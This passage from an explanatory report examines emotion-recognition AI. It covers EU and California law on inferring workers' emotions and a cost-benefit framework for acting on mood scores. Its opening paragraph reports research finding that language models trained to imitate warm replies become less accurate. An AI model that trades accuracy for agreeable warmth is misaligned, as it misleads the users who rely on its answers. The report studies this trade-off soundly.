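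This is good evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy, but indirect evidence about pursuing positive emotion. The researchers trained the models to imitate warm replies and didn't use a classifier to reward them for users' moods. They also didn't measure whether anyone felt better. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may have learned to disagree kindly, as a good therapist does. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of kind disagreement, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but leave open whether either would work.

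### What the law allows

Employers are an obvious market for emotion scores. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) describes patent filings by Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia for reading emotion from people's expressions or voices. It argues that the best office work comes from focus and thought, which rarely make people smile. Even a perfectly accurate happiness score would therefore be a poor measure of such work.

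The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education since 2 February 2025. *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems* explains the ban by citing "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems, and notes that expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one person. Barrett and colleagues' review of faces supports the doubts about reliability and specificity, and the gap between American and Japanese viewers supports the doubt about generalisability.

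The recital's other reason for the ban is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. Even a perfectly accurate classifier wouldn't remove that imbalance, so this reason would still apply.

The ban has exceptions for medical and safety uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's guidelines interpret them narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing fraud or theft doesn't qualify, and the medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. A system that detects a pilot's fatigue is outside the ban because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion. The ban covers recruitment and school admissions.

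Text alone falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only inference from *biometric data*. This means personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face. The guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. Reading what someone wrote doesn't measure their body or behaviour. But the guidelines do count inferring emotions from keystrokes, or how someone types, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

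An employer can therefore score the wording of an employee's emails without breaking this ban, though data protection law still applies. The distinction between text and faces has little to do with reliability, since text scores have many of the same weaknesses as face scores. The ban also doesn't cover customers. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call centre that tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice, which the Act forbids. Tracking callers' anger by voice is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk.

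The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whose amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, left the ban on emotion recognition unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. It also postponed, to 2 December 2027, the duties for a class of high-risk systems that includes emotion recognition outside work and education.

California's governor signed a similar workplace law, AB 1883, on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict emotional states, or to collect neural data. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500. The law sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, following California's usual schedule.

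Some descriptions of the law are wrong. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of emotional AI at work* treats facial expressions and voice as "neural data", but the law's text excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Inferring emotion from a face falls under the law's other prohibition. GovBuddy's summary mentions limits on facial recognition and a right for employees to sue, but legislators removed both from earlier drafts, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are now responsible for enforcement.

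California's ban extends beyond biometric data because its definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect employees' communications. An employer who used AI to infer anger from staff emails would therefore appear to break it. Scoring a document's tone might be legal if nobody uses the score to infer how the writer feels. The law exempts some aviation and defense work under federal requirements. It also lets employers use surveillance tools to ensure safety, but the wording doesn't make clear whether those tools may infer emotions.

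### Comparing uses by what a wrong score does

Most uses of these scores remain legal, and they differ enormously in how much harm a mistake can do. Let $q$ be the probability that a flagged person really is furious, $B$ the benefit of acting when they are, and $C$ the harm of acting when they aren't. Acting on the flag does more good than harm on average when

$$qB > (1-q)\,C, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

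In the hypothetical call centre with 10,000 calls, the trigger flagged 180 furious callers and 490 others, so $q$ is about 0.27. If a correct transfer gains 5 points and a mistaken one loses 1, the threshold is 0.17 and the transfers are worthwhile. If the system instead closes accounts, and a wrong closure loses 50 points while a correct one still gains 5, the threshold is 0.91. The company would then have to cut its mistakes from 490 to 18 to break even.

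How easily someone can reverse a decision affects $C$, since a mistake that lasts an hour usually does less harm than one that lasts a month.

| Use | What a wrong score does | How easily someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report on customers' mood | Barely moves the average, unless many scores share the error | Staff can read the messages before acting |
| Flag for a person to review | Wastes a few minutes, or leaves an angry customer unnoticed | Easy for a false alarm, hard for a missed case |
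| Automatic transfer to another team | Adds to the caller's wait | The new team can transfer the caller back |
| Reward for training a chatbot | Teaches a mistake that many customers then encounter | The company can restore the old model, but not unsay what it said |
| Account closure without review | Cuts off a customer who did nothing wrong | An appeal may take days |
| Priority of an emergency call | Delays help | Sometimes impossible |

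Human review makes the second use much safer than the fifth, but reviewers can only correct the 490 false alarms. They will never see the 20 furious callers the trigger missed. They may also defer to the classifier. On crime prediction, the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for reviewers with the training and authority to question a system's output and stop its use.

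California will soon require something similar for decisions about jobs. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), another new law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer who relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision with other relevant information, so rereading the same score presumably wouldn't be enough. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

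Decisions made without human review have no such check, which is why Microsoft advises against them where the impact is high. A woman hiding from an intruder may give her address to the emergency operator in a quiet, level voice. A system that ranks calls by how frightened the caller sounds could put her behind someone shouting about a neighbour's party. Even a perfect measure of fear would only rank callers by how afraid they were, but the dispatcher needs to know who is in danger.
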